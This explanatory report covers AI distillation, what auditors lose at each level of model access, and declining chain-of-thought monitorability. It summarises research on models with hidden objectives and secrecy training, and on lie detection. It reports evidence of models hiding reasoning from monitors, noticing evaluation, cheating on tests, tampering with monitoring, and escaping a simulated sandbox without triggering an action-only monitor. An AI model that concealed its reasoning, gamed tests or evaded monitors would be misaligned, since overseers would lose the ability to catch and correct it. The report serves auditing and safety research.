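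Lambert also points out that developers can't simply add Claude's answers to their training data and expect a better model. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's output unexpectedly makes a student model worse. For example, when Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen student on R1's answers without any reasoning, its MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0%.

Based on Lambert's estimate, if Anthropic's defences had cut the whole harvest by 90%, the copiers would still have had 15 to 40 billion tokens, which is comparable to Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. But a 99% cut would have left them with 1.5 to 4 billion, and they would have had to choose their questions much more carefully.

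Copiers can also benefit from a model without collecting any reasoning. In another Interconnects article, Lambert explains that developers use stronger models to compare answers and check solutions as well as to write examples. Anthropic says copiers have used Claude to grade answers and to invent tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Hiding traces doesn't prevent either use, because a grade may be a single number and a practice task is useful without a solution.

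Javaheri and colleagues made an independent measurement on a small scale. They trained five small models with reinforcement learning alone, and again with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' average scores on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Points added by distillation |
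|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 |

Distillation added six or seven points to the scores of the Gemma and Llama models, which were already very weak at mathematics, but hardly anything to those of the Qwen models. These students learned from other small models, so a teacher such as Claude might have helped them more. Still, the results suggest that the value of copying depends heavily on what the student can already do. A strong Chinese laboratory may gain little from copying Claude's answers to ordinary mathematics problems. It could gain much more in areas where Claude is well ahead, and according to Anthropic, the February campaigns targeted those areas.

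These results can't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Javaheri and colleagues note that, before the new accusations of 2026, DeepSeek's developers had rebutted the early allegations about R1, partly in a *Nature* paper. Training a leading model with and without copied data would answer the question but would be enormously expensive.

The new defences may provide an easier test. If copying matters as much as Anthropic says, Chinese models that begin training after the defences took effect should fall further behind in coding and tool use, the skills that copiers wanted most. If they don't, Anthropic's claim will look weaker, unless their developers have found another American model to copy.

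## What do auditors lose at each level of access?

Auditors who see only a model's final answers miss a great deal. Deeper access helps much more with some questions than with others, and auditors can't yet make good use of all of it. Most of the evidence comes from small models, or from models that researchers altered for their experiments, because very few outsiders can run such experiments on a leading closed model.

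### An auditing game with four teams

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned to give answers that would score highly with the software used to grade it in training, even when that made the answers worse for users. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could use the model only through an interface and did not find it. Goyal and colleagues cite this difference as earlier evidence that access matters.

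Four teams are too few to prove much. If access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, it would have been the restricted team a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. To separate such effects, researchers have to repeat the same audit many times and change one thing at a time.

### Access, queries and computing power

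Goyal and colleagues did this by replacing human auditors with software. For each of three audit tasks, they trained probes, small neural networks that produce a verdict from whatever the auditor can see of a model. They varied three resources: how much of the model the probe could see, the number of queries the auditor could make, and the number of parameters in the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added raw scores or logprobs, and later levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

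They present the results as level curves, like the contour lines on a map. Each curve connects combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Suppose one curve passes through "answers only, 3,000 queries" and "one hidden layer, 100 queries". An auditor refused the hidden layer could then make up for it with 30 times as many queries. If the curves run parallel to the query axis, extra queries do not improve the audit and cannot replace the missing access.

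The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Across 1,650 small classifiers, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe was large enough to use them. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The outputs already contain the information this audit needs, so the auditor mostly needs more of them. Comparing approval rates for 50 people in each group would typically give an error of about eight points, while comparing 5,000 in each would reduce it to less than one.

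Access mattered far more when the developer was dishonest. In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might report the decision for a similar applicant who gets the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and a perfect probe gets 1.

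Probes given only the classifier's yes or no stayed at 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is much better than guessing but too weak to support an accusation. A zero-knowledge proof that the model produced this answer from this input would settle the question without the auditor seeing any layer.

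### Lies in four language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model either to be truthful or to deceive, and the model then judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table shows average AUROC. The top left figure was calculated by subtracting the reported gain due to extra data.

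| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer, and on Mistral they could make up for it completely. Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

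Given these diminishing returns, a company could compromise on a test like this one by letting an auditor analyse a single layer and keeping the others to itself. But how much an auditor loses without access to any hidden layers also depends on the model. With only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would underestimate the access an auditor of Mistral needs.

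The experiment probably exaggerates how much an auditor needs that layer. Its text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in the replies, without their order. An auditor who knows that Paris is not in Italy needs no probe to spot the error in a reply that places it there. The experiment also reduced the logprobs to eight summary numbers per reply. A model computes its raw scores from its final hidden vector, so the full set of scores contains nearly everything in that vector. Access to all of them might have given the probes much of the gain they got from the hidden layer.

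### Why more access sometimes made lie detection worse

Real auditors don't know in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on three kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. In the first, the model denied knowing something because the user expressed harmful intent. In the second, harmful intent led the model to choose a different answer than it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, the model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

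With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. The probes did worst when the model changed its chosen answer, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. On these lies they did best with logprobs, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse.

The likely explanation is overfitting, in which a probe learns details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Every lie in the training data followed an instruction to deceive. That instruction was not in the probe's input, but it was in the model's, so the hidden layers may have contained traces of it. A probe could score well by detecting that the model had been told to lie, then fail when a model lied for another reason. This mistake is much less likely with only eight numbers about the logprobs. Consistent with this, the drop for Llama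 was smallest on the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

Extra data had a similar effect. Performance on unfamiliar lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts, then declined slightly when the probe had hidden layers, even as performance on the familiar kind kept improving. Larger probes improved performance on unfamiliar lies by only 0.03. An auditor would probably gain more from examples of several kinds of lie than from more layers or more examples of the same kind.

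Goyal and colleagues accept that their three tasks do not represent all audits. The first two used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. But the charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, so every combination looks somewhat better than an auditor could expect. The probes also needed labelled examples of lies, which an outside auditor of an unreleased model may not have.

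### Searching for a behaviour nobody has described

A lie detector tests for one known problem, but an auditor often has to find out what the problem is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the auditing game into a test that software can repeat thousands of times. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models.

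The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and control its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
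| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor has written, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
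| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not require access to the model's internals. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. When models had learned from example conversations instead, white-box tools made almost no difference. Black-box tools had a modest advantage on these models, which largely disappeared after the stronger secrecy training.

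Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good clues without improving the audit. The auditing agent used some tools too little, failed to tell useful results from noise, or did not turn a clue into the right guess. Extra information could also distract it. With ordinary chat, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 when it also had the Petri transcripts. The transcripts did help it find a different behaviour, undue deference to users, raising its success from 17 runs to 41.

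AuditBench weakens the claim that auditors can already get better results from white-box access, but it does not show that the access is worthless. A more capable agent, or a person, might use the same tools better. The tools were also fixed, and most extracted activations from 50 general prompts, whereas an expert with a specific suspicion could target the search.

The results also don't show that ordinary customers have enough access. The best techniques require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a chat product does not provide. An auditor limited to chat would get the results in the first row of the table. A company could raise that auditor's chances considerably by allowing raw text completion, without revealing any activations. Even then, an auditor with one right guess among ten would not have a finding until they worked out which guess was right.

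### What reasoning traces add

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to reasoning traces, and the Llama models in AuditBench do not write any. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured what an auditor loses without traces by giving open reasoning models questions that contained a misleading hint. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model wrote in its trace that the hint had influenced it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was above 90%.

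Models mentioned the hint in the answer but not in the trace in only 0.5% of cases, so the answer adds little for an auditor who already has the trace. In 11.8% of cases, models acknowledged the hint in neither, and the paper suggests that auditors need activations for those cases.

Traces also reveal intentions that don't show in an agent's actions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), reading them helped when an agent wrote about a secret side task but used its tools normally. The paper's main monitors are still designed to read only actions, because traces may be unavailable or untruthful. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small models that pass text through the same layers several times, and found that monitors did much worse without the reasoning. In several examples, extra passes made the final answer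 shorter, and it no longer explained the link to a hint, though the reasoning still did.

Auditors who read summaries probably miss less than those who see only the answer and more than those who see the full trace, depending on what the summarising model leaves out. A company could measure the loss by giving one monitor the raw traces of 1,000 test runs and another the summaries of the same runs. If the first caught 100 cases of misconduct and the second caught 60, auditors who read summaries would know roughly how much they were missing. The company already has both the traces and the summaries, and publishing the two totals would give copiers nothing to train on.

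Some problems would be almost impossible to find without seeing the model's reasoning. For example, a model in training might consider how its answers will shape later versions of itself and choose the answer most likely to preserve its current goals.

A model may write exactly the same answer whether it gives it because it is right or to influence its own training, so an auditor would have great difficulty detecting the second motive from answers alone. Anyone who runs an open model can read its traces and look for such reasoning. With a closed model, outsiders could learn of it only if the company let them read raw traces or reported such cases itself.

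### Why traces are becoming weaker evidence

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called reading traces promising but warned that developers might lose the opportunity to do it. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, also calls the method valuable but fragile. The brief advises companies to publish standard measurements of how well people can follow their models' reasoning and, other things being equal, to avoid training traces to "look nice".

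AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that monitorability had begun to decline. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested unreleased models for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) and found that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

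One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model tested could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Early in the year, METR had concluded that no leading model could carry out long chains of reasoning without leaving a trace. A 40-minute problem may need fewer steps than METR had in mind, but models are getting closer to that length. When a model solves a problem this way, copiers have no written reasoning to train on, but auditors also can't recover the reasoning from any document the company holds.

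Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't measure how often models leave content out without being told to. Some models also behave as if they are being observed. In 96% of the runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

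AISI also measured how often models could get past a monitor that sees only their actions. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can do. In the least protected version of the sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing an unreleased version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, the test shows how much an auditor with only a record of actions may now miss.

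OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes reasoning traces less useful for monitoring. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without writing their reasoning down, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make it easier for a model to control what it wrote. These are ordinary ways of improving a model, so OpenAI expects traces to become less useful as models become more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same when the company released Astra, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company did not intend this.

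Even an honest and readable trace may not alert an auditor. AISI found that models that had cheated in cybersecurity tests described their actions as wrong less than half the time and often presented them as permitted. They also seldom flagged the cheating in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a model treats a shortcut as allowed, its trace can be honest without mentioning cheating. To catch this, the auditor has to know the rules of the test and compare the trace with a record of the model's actions.

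According to AISI, monitoring remains useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning was still transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Traces are therefore most useful to auditors now. If the decline continues, auditors will depend more on activations, which companies consider riskier to share and which the agent in AuditBench could rarely use effectively.

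### Distillation as an audit method

Auditors could also learn about a model by copying it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained student models on the outputs of models that conceal something, and then questioned the students. They reasoned that a student may learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the concealment.

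They used 14 of the AuditBench models as teachers, one for each hidden behaviour, all with the weaker secrecy training. They collected each teacher's answers to ordinary chat questions and the logprobs of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B, the model the teachers were made from, to match those logprobs. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants, and collected four answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer revealed the hidden behaviour.

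| Instructions given with the questions | Teacher's answers that revealed the behaviour | Student's answers that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A generic identity | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| The most direct request for disclosure | 22% | 65% |

The difference was large enough to help someone who did not know what to look for. Given three answers to the most direct request, an AI auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. Distillation alone produced few false confessions. When the teacher had no hidden behaviour, the student confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours in at most 1.5% of its answers. The other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, came up in 16.5%, mostly because the direct request led the model to make up a goal.

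The students learned about behaviours that the training data barely showed. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on, which single replies can't show. Its students still described the behaviour in over 80% of answers to the direct request, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. When the researchers repeated the experiment with text alone and removed every example that displayed the hidden behaviour, confession rates hardly changed. Hinton and colleagues' small network had similarly learned to recognise a 3 from a larger network's probabilities for other digits.

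The method apparently works only if the student shares the teacher's pretrained base. Llama models with eight billion parameters, trained on the same data, confessed in only 18% of answers to the direct request, slightly less than the teachers themselves. Prasanna and colleagues now recommend using the suspect model's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the student. The method also revealed much less about teachers with the stronger secrecy training, whose students confessed in 7% of answers. The researchers scored each student at its most revealing checkpoint, and they tested only models that do not write reasoning traces. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model capable enough to recognise an audit and hide from it.

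An auditor using this method would appear to a company's defences to be copying the model. The experiment used about 32,000 questions and answers for each teacher, and the method worked better with logprobs than with text alone. Terms of use that forbid only building competing models would allow it, since the auditor discards the student after questioning it. A ban on all training with a model's outputs would prohibit it, and automatic blocks on bulk prompting would prevent it unless auditors were exempt.

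For a closed model, the auditor would need the company's help in any case, because only the company has the earlier checkpoint. The company could train the student on its own servers, let the auditor question it there, and then delete it. The auditor would see the student's answers but not the logprobs or either set of weights.

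## Could auditors' access itself leak capabilities?

Auditors' access adds some risk that a model's abilities will leak, because each auditor is another possible source of reasoning traces for a copier. Someone could steal traces from the auditor's computers, an employee of the auditor could disclose them, or a copier could pose as an auditor to collect them. Auditors may also learn how a company trains its models, and a rival could imitate those methods without collecting any of the model's output.

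### How much material an audit produces

An audit produces far less text than a distillation campaign. Suppose an auditor runs a model ten times on each of 2,000 tasks, at 5,000 tokens per run. These illustrative figures would give 20,000 transcripts and 100 million tokens. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 together involved over 16 million exchanges, more than 800 times as many. Even the smallest, DeepSeek's, was more than seven times the size of this audit.

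But the copiers in those campaigns saw only what customers see, and auditors sometimes see much more. For example, four companies gave METR raw traces for its pilot in early 2026. Such traces have also become harder to get elsewhere. A campaign the size of the one in July 2026 might extract only 144 raw traces against OpenAI's latest defences, while the example audit contains 20,000. As companies improve their public defences, auditors' files become more attractive to thieves.

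### What a model learned from 1,000 traces

A small set of reasoning traces can be enough to improve a model considerably. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to produce a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed faulty examples and most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, on those examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

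| Test | Questions | Before training | After training on 1,000 traces | With budget forcing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, competition mathematics | 30 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 198 | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons. Software can cut the reasoning off at a limit, or add the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that it continues and perhaps corrects a mistake. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models' scores can rise with the length of their reasoning whether or not they were trained on distilled traces, and that this pattern comes mainly from cutting the reasoning short. The model made the gains in the table's fourth column without budget forcing, so that finding doesn't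 explain them.

AIME24 has only 30 questions, so its scores are imprecise, but the model also solved 43 more of the 500 problems in MATH500. With budget forcing, it solved 17 of the AIME24 problems, one fewer than Gemini. The model improved even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the traces correct.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on the whole collection was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. When they selected 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, scores on AIME24 were around 30% lower on average.

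The s1 training set has 1,000 traces, and the example audit would contain 20 times as many transcripts, so the audit's small size alone would not protect the company. A thief might still find the transcripts less useful than the s1 traces, because the transcripts would cover only 2,000 different tasks, perhaps on a few subjects, and the auditor would have chosen those tasks to test the model rather than to train another one.

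The s1 result also overstates what a leading rival would gain from the same mathematics traces today. Such a rival already has models that reason at length, and Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation added very little to small Qwen models that also received reinforcement learning. The rival would not have to steal such traces either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the later s1.1 models used traces from DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, instead of Gemini's.

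A leak would do the most damage in areas where a closed model is well ahead of any model with downloadable weights, and audits of dangerous capabilities often focus on those areas. A thousand traces of an unreleased model finding and exploiting software flaws with its safeguards off could be more useful to someone copying the model than millions of ordinary conversations. Companies therefore have good reason to control where auditors' transcripts go, even if there are few of them.

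### Theft from an auditor's systems

An auditor may hold both transcripts and the keys that let its software send requests to a model. A stolen key can be more useful than stolen transcripts, because the thief can ask the model new questions until someone cancels the key.

METR lost a key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, that would buy 30 billion tokens, 300 times as many as the example audit uses.

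METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use huge numbers of tokens. Its credits were also free, so it received no bill, and nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. The key worked only for public models, so the attacker got free use of them but no hidden reasoning. The researcher had no access to anything more sensitive, and METR limits each person's access, which kept the damage small.

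That separation partly failed two months later. METR's public website for reading transcripts used a database that was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive models got in by mistake. A bug also made unpublished data accessible. Meanwhile, attackers were probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. METR had received a tip that the attackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models.

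The attackers tried the vulnerable part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultants confirmed its findings about the March theft, but the only public account of either incident is METR's own.

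METR has since moved its public services to systems separate from its internal ones, hired a head of security and added spending alerts to keys where possible. An evaluator who works on the company's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, avoids much of this risk because the traces never have to reach the evaluator's systems.

### Disclosure by people with legitimate access

In April 2026, outsiders used an evaluation contractor's access to reach a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*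 (2026). The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company to locate the model. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The public can't tell whether the firm was testing the model's safety or doing more routine work, such as scoring its answers. In either case, the incident shows that unauthorized users can gain access to a model through someone hired to assess models. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Neither this case nor METR's two incidents is known to have given a rival any traces to train on.

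Testers may also share access on purpose because they object to what a company is doing. In November 2024, artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, opened it to the public in protest at what they called exploitative practices (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*, the artists said OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners". Public access lasted only a few hours.

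OpenAI could end access to Sora that quickly because it still held the weights. Meta could not cut off access to its LLaMA model in 2023 because it had let selected researchers download it. Meta approved them case by case, but within weeks someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan, CyberScoop reported, and copies spread across the internet. Senators including Hawley (2023) then wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk. Auditors who work through structured access never hold the weights, so they could not leak them this way.

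### What one conversation can reveal

Unlike traces, training methods are easy to remember and pass on. Suppose an evaluator learns that a company gets better results by training on certain kinds of tasks in a particular order. The evaluator could describe this to a friend at a rival company in a minute, and the rival might save months of failed experiments. It could also help the rival to learn how much computing power the company used, since some methods only work once a training run is large enough. The rival would still need the chips and engineers to use the idea.

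When METR protects companies' data, it treats hidden traces and the output of unreleased models as sensitive, but puts architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in a higher category. Anthropic seems to have similar priorities. When it redacted much of METR's October assessment, it said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival could use such information without distilling a model.

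A breach at a supplier can expose AI companies' methods. Nolan (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, had confirmed a breach. Hackers had attacked it through LiteLLM, software it used. The stolen material may include AI companies' training strategies and the ways they select and label data (The Next Web, 2026). Mercor is not an auditor, but an auditor that works with several companies could also hold several companies' secrets. Details from the breach also helped the forum members find Mythos, so even minor technical information can make a later intrusion easier.

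In February 2026, METR described how it tries to prevent such leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group inside METR can see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model can run it and read its output. Each evaluation also has its own private copy of the relevant software, so someone who gets into one project does not automatically see the others.

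Some of the rules deal with accidental hints. Staff learn not to put sensitive names in calendar entries, because the screens outside meeting rooms may display them. They must also be careful about betting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge, and about denying that METR has access to a model. If an employee readily says that METR is not testing one company's new model but refuses to answer about another's, a listener can guess that METR is testing the second. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

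These precautions matter more because METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. But rules like METR's work only if staff follow them. The researcher whose key was stolen had put it on a personal server, and METR clarified its policy on this only after the theft.

Codenames and private project groups give little protection once an evaluator leaves to work for a rival. A duty of confidentiality can outlast the job, but it is hard to enforce when the secret is an idea the rival might have had anyway. A waiting period before joining a rival helps more, because training methods go out of date, but it makes the work less attractive in a field that is short of qualified evaluators. Companies already run this risk with their own employees, who also change jobs and greatly outnumber outside evaluators. Six more people who know a company's methods add to the risk, but probably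 not by much.

### Copiers who pose as auditors

A copier who gains access by posing as an auditor can choose the questions, whereas someone who steals an honest auditor's transcripts gets only the results of that auditor's tests. The impostor could pick difficult and varied tasks, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, and ask about the skills a rival most lacks.

Copiers have already exploited Anthropic's security research programmes to open fraudulent accounts. In the campaigns of February 2026, fraudulent accounts sent an average of about 670 requests each. An impostor allowed to carry out the example audit would collect as many replies as 30 of those accounts, and could get the raw traces too. If the company had also exempted auditors from its distillation checks, it would not get the usual warnings.

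Companies can reduce this risk by treating applicants to a research programme differently from auditors under contract. The programme could offer ordinary access with protection against wrongful bans, but no raw traces. For a contracted audit, the company can confirm each person's identity with the auditor's management, using contact details it already has, and limit the number of transcripts based on the agreed test plan. For example, a key issued for 20,000 transcripts might stop working after 25,000. Such a limit would also have reduced METR's loss in March.

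### Matching protections to secrets

Companies and auditors need different protections for different kinds of secret.

| What might leak | What a rival could do with it | Suitable protections |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and logprobs | Train a model on them | Keep them on the company's machines or in an enclave; restrict downloads; delete unneeded copies |
| A key to an unreleased model | Ask new questions until someone cancels the key | Approved devices; short expiry dates; limits on use; alerts |
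| Training methods, architecture and computing power | Imitate the company's approach | Tell few people; use codenames; require confidentiality and waiting periods |
| Weights | Run and retrain the model indefinitely | Keep them on the company's servers |

An enclave can keep traces from an auditor who needs only a score, but it can't protect what an evaluator already knows about how a company trains its models. Limiting downloads doesn't help either, because a training method may fit in one sentence. The best protection is to let evaluators learn such details only when a safety question depends on them. For example, METR needed to know about a model's architecture to find out whether it could reason without leaving a trace, but didn't need to know how much the company had spent on chips.

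Deleting traces after an audit leaves less to steal, but it prevents anyone from checking the auditor's work later. The company could keep the only full copy for a fixed period and give the auditor a fingerprint of the files, so the auditor could show whether the company had changed them. Another approved evaluator could then repeat the analysis on the company's premises. The fingerprint would not help if the company deleted the files early, which is another reason to legally require the company to keep them.

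## Can the public rely on findings whose evidence is redacted?

The public can put some trust in findings whose evidence it can't see, but much less than in findings that others can check. In 2026, AI companies redacted METR's reports on two investigations before publication. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. OpenAI removed less from an investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but had limited in advance what the investigators could ask.

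### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and staffing, and time with employees who could explain the figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. One of the most useful facts it learned was when each model became available to most employees, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

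Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Bot Mutiny and Lorica, 2026) gives the main results.

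| Estimate | New rate as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only error in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR got the wider range by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up, while 2.9 would mean it now makes almost three years of its former progress in one year. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

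AP (2026) summarized the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

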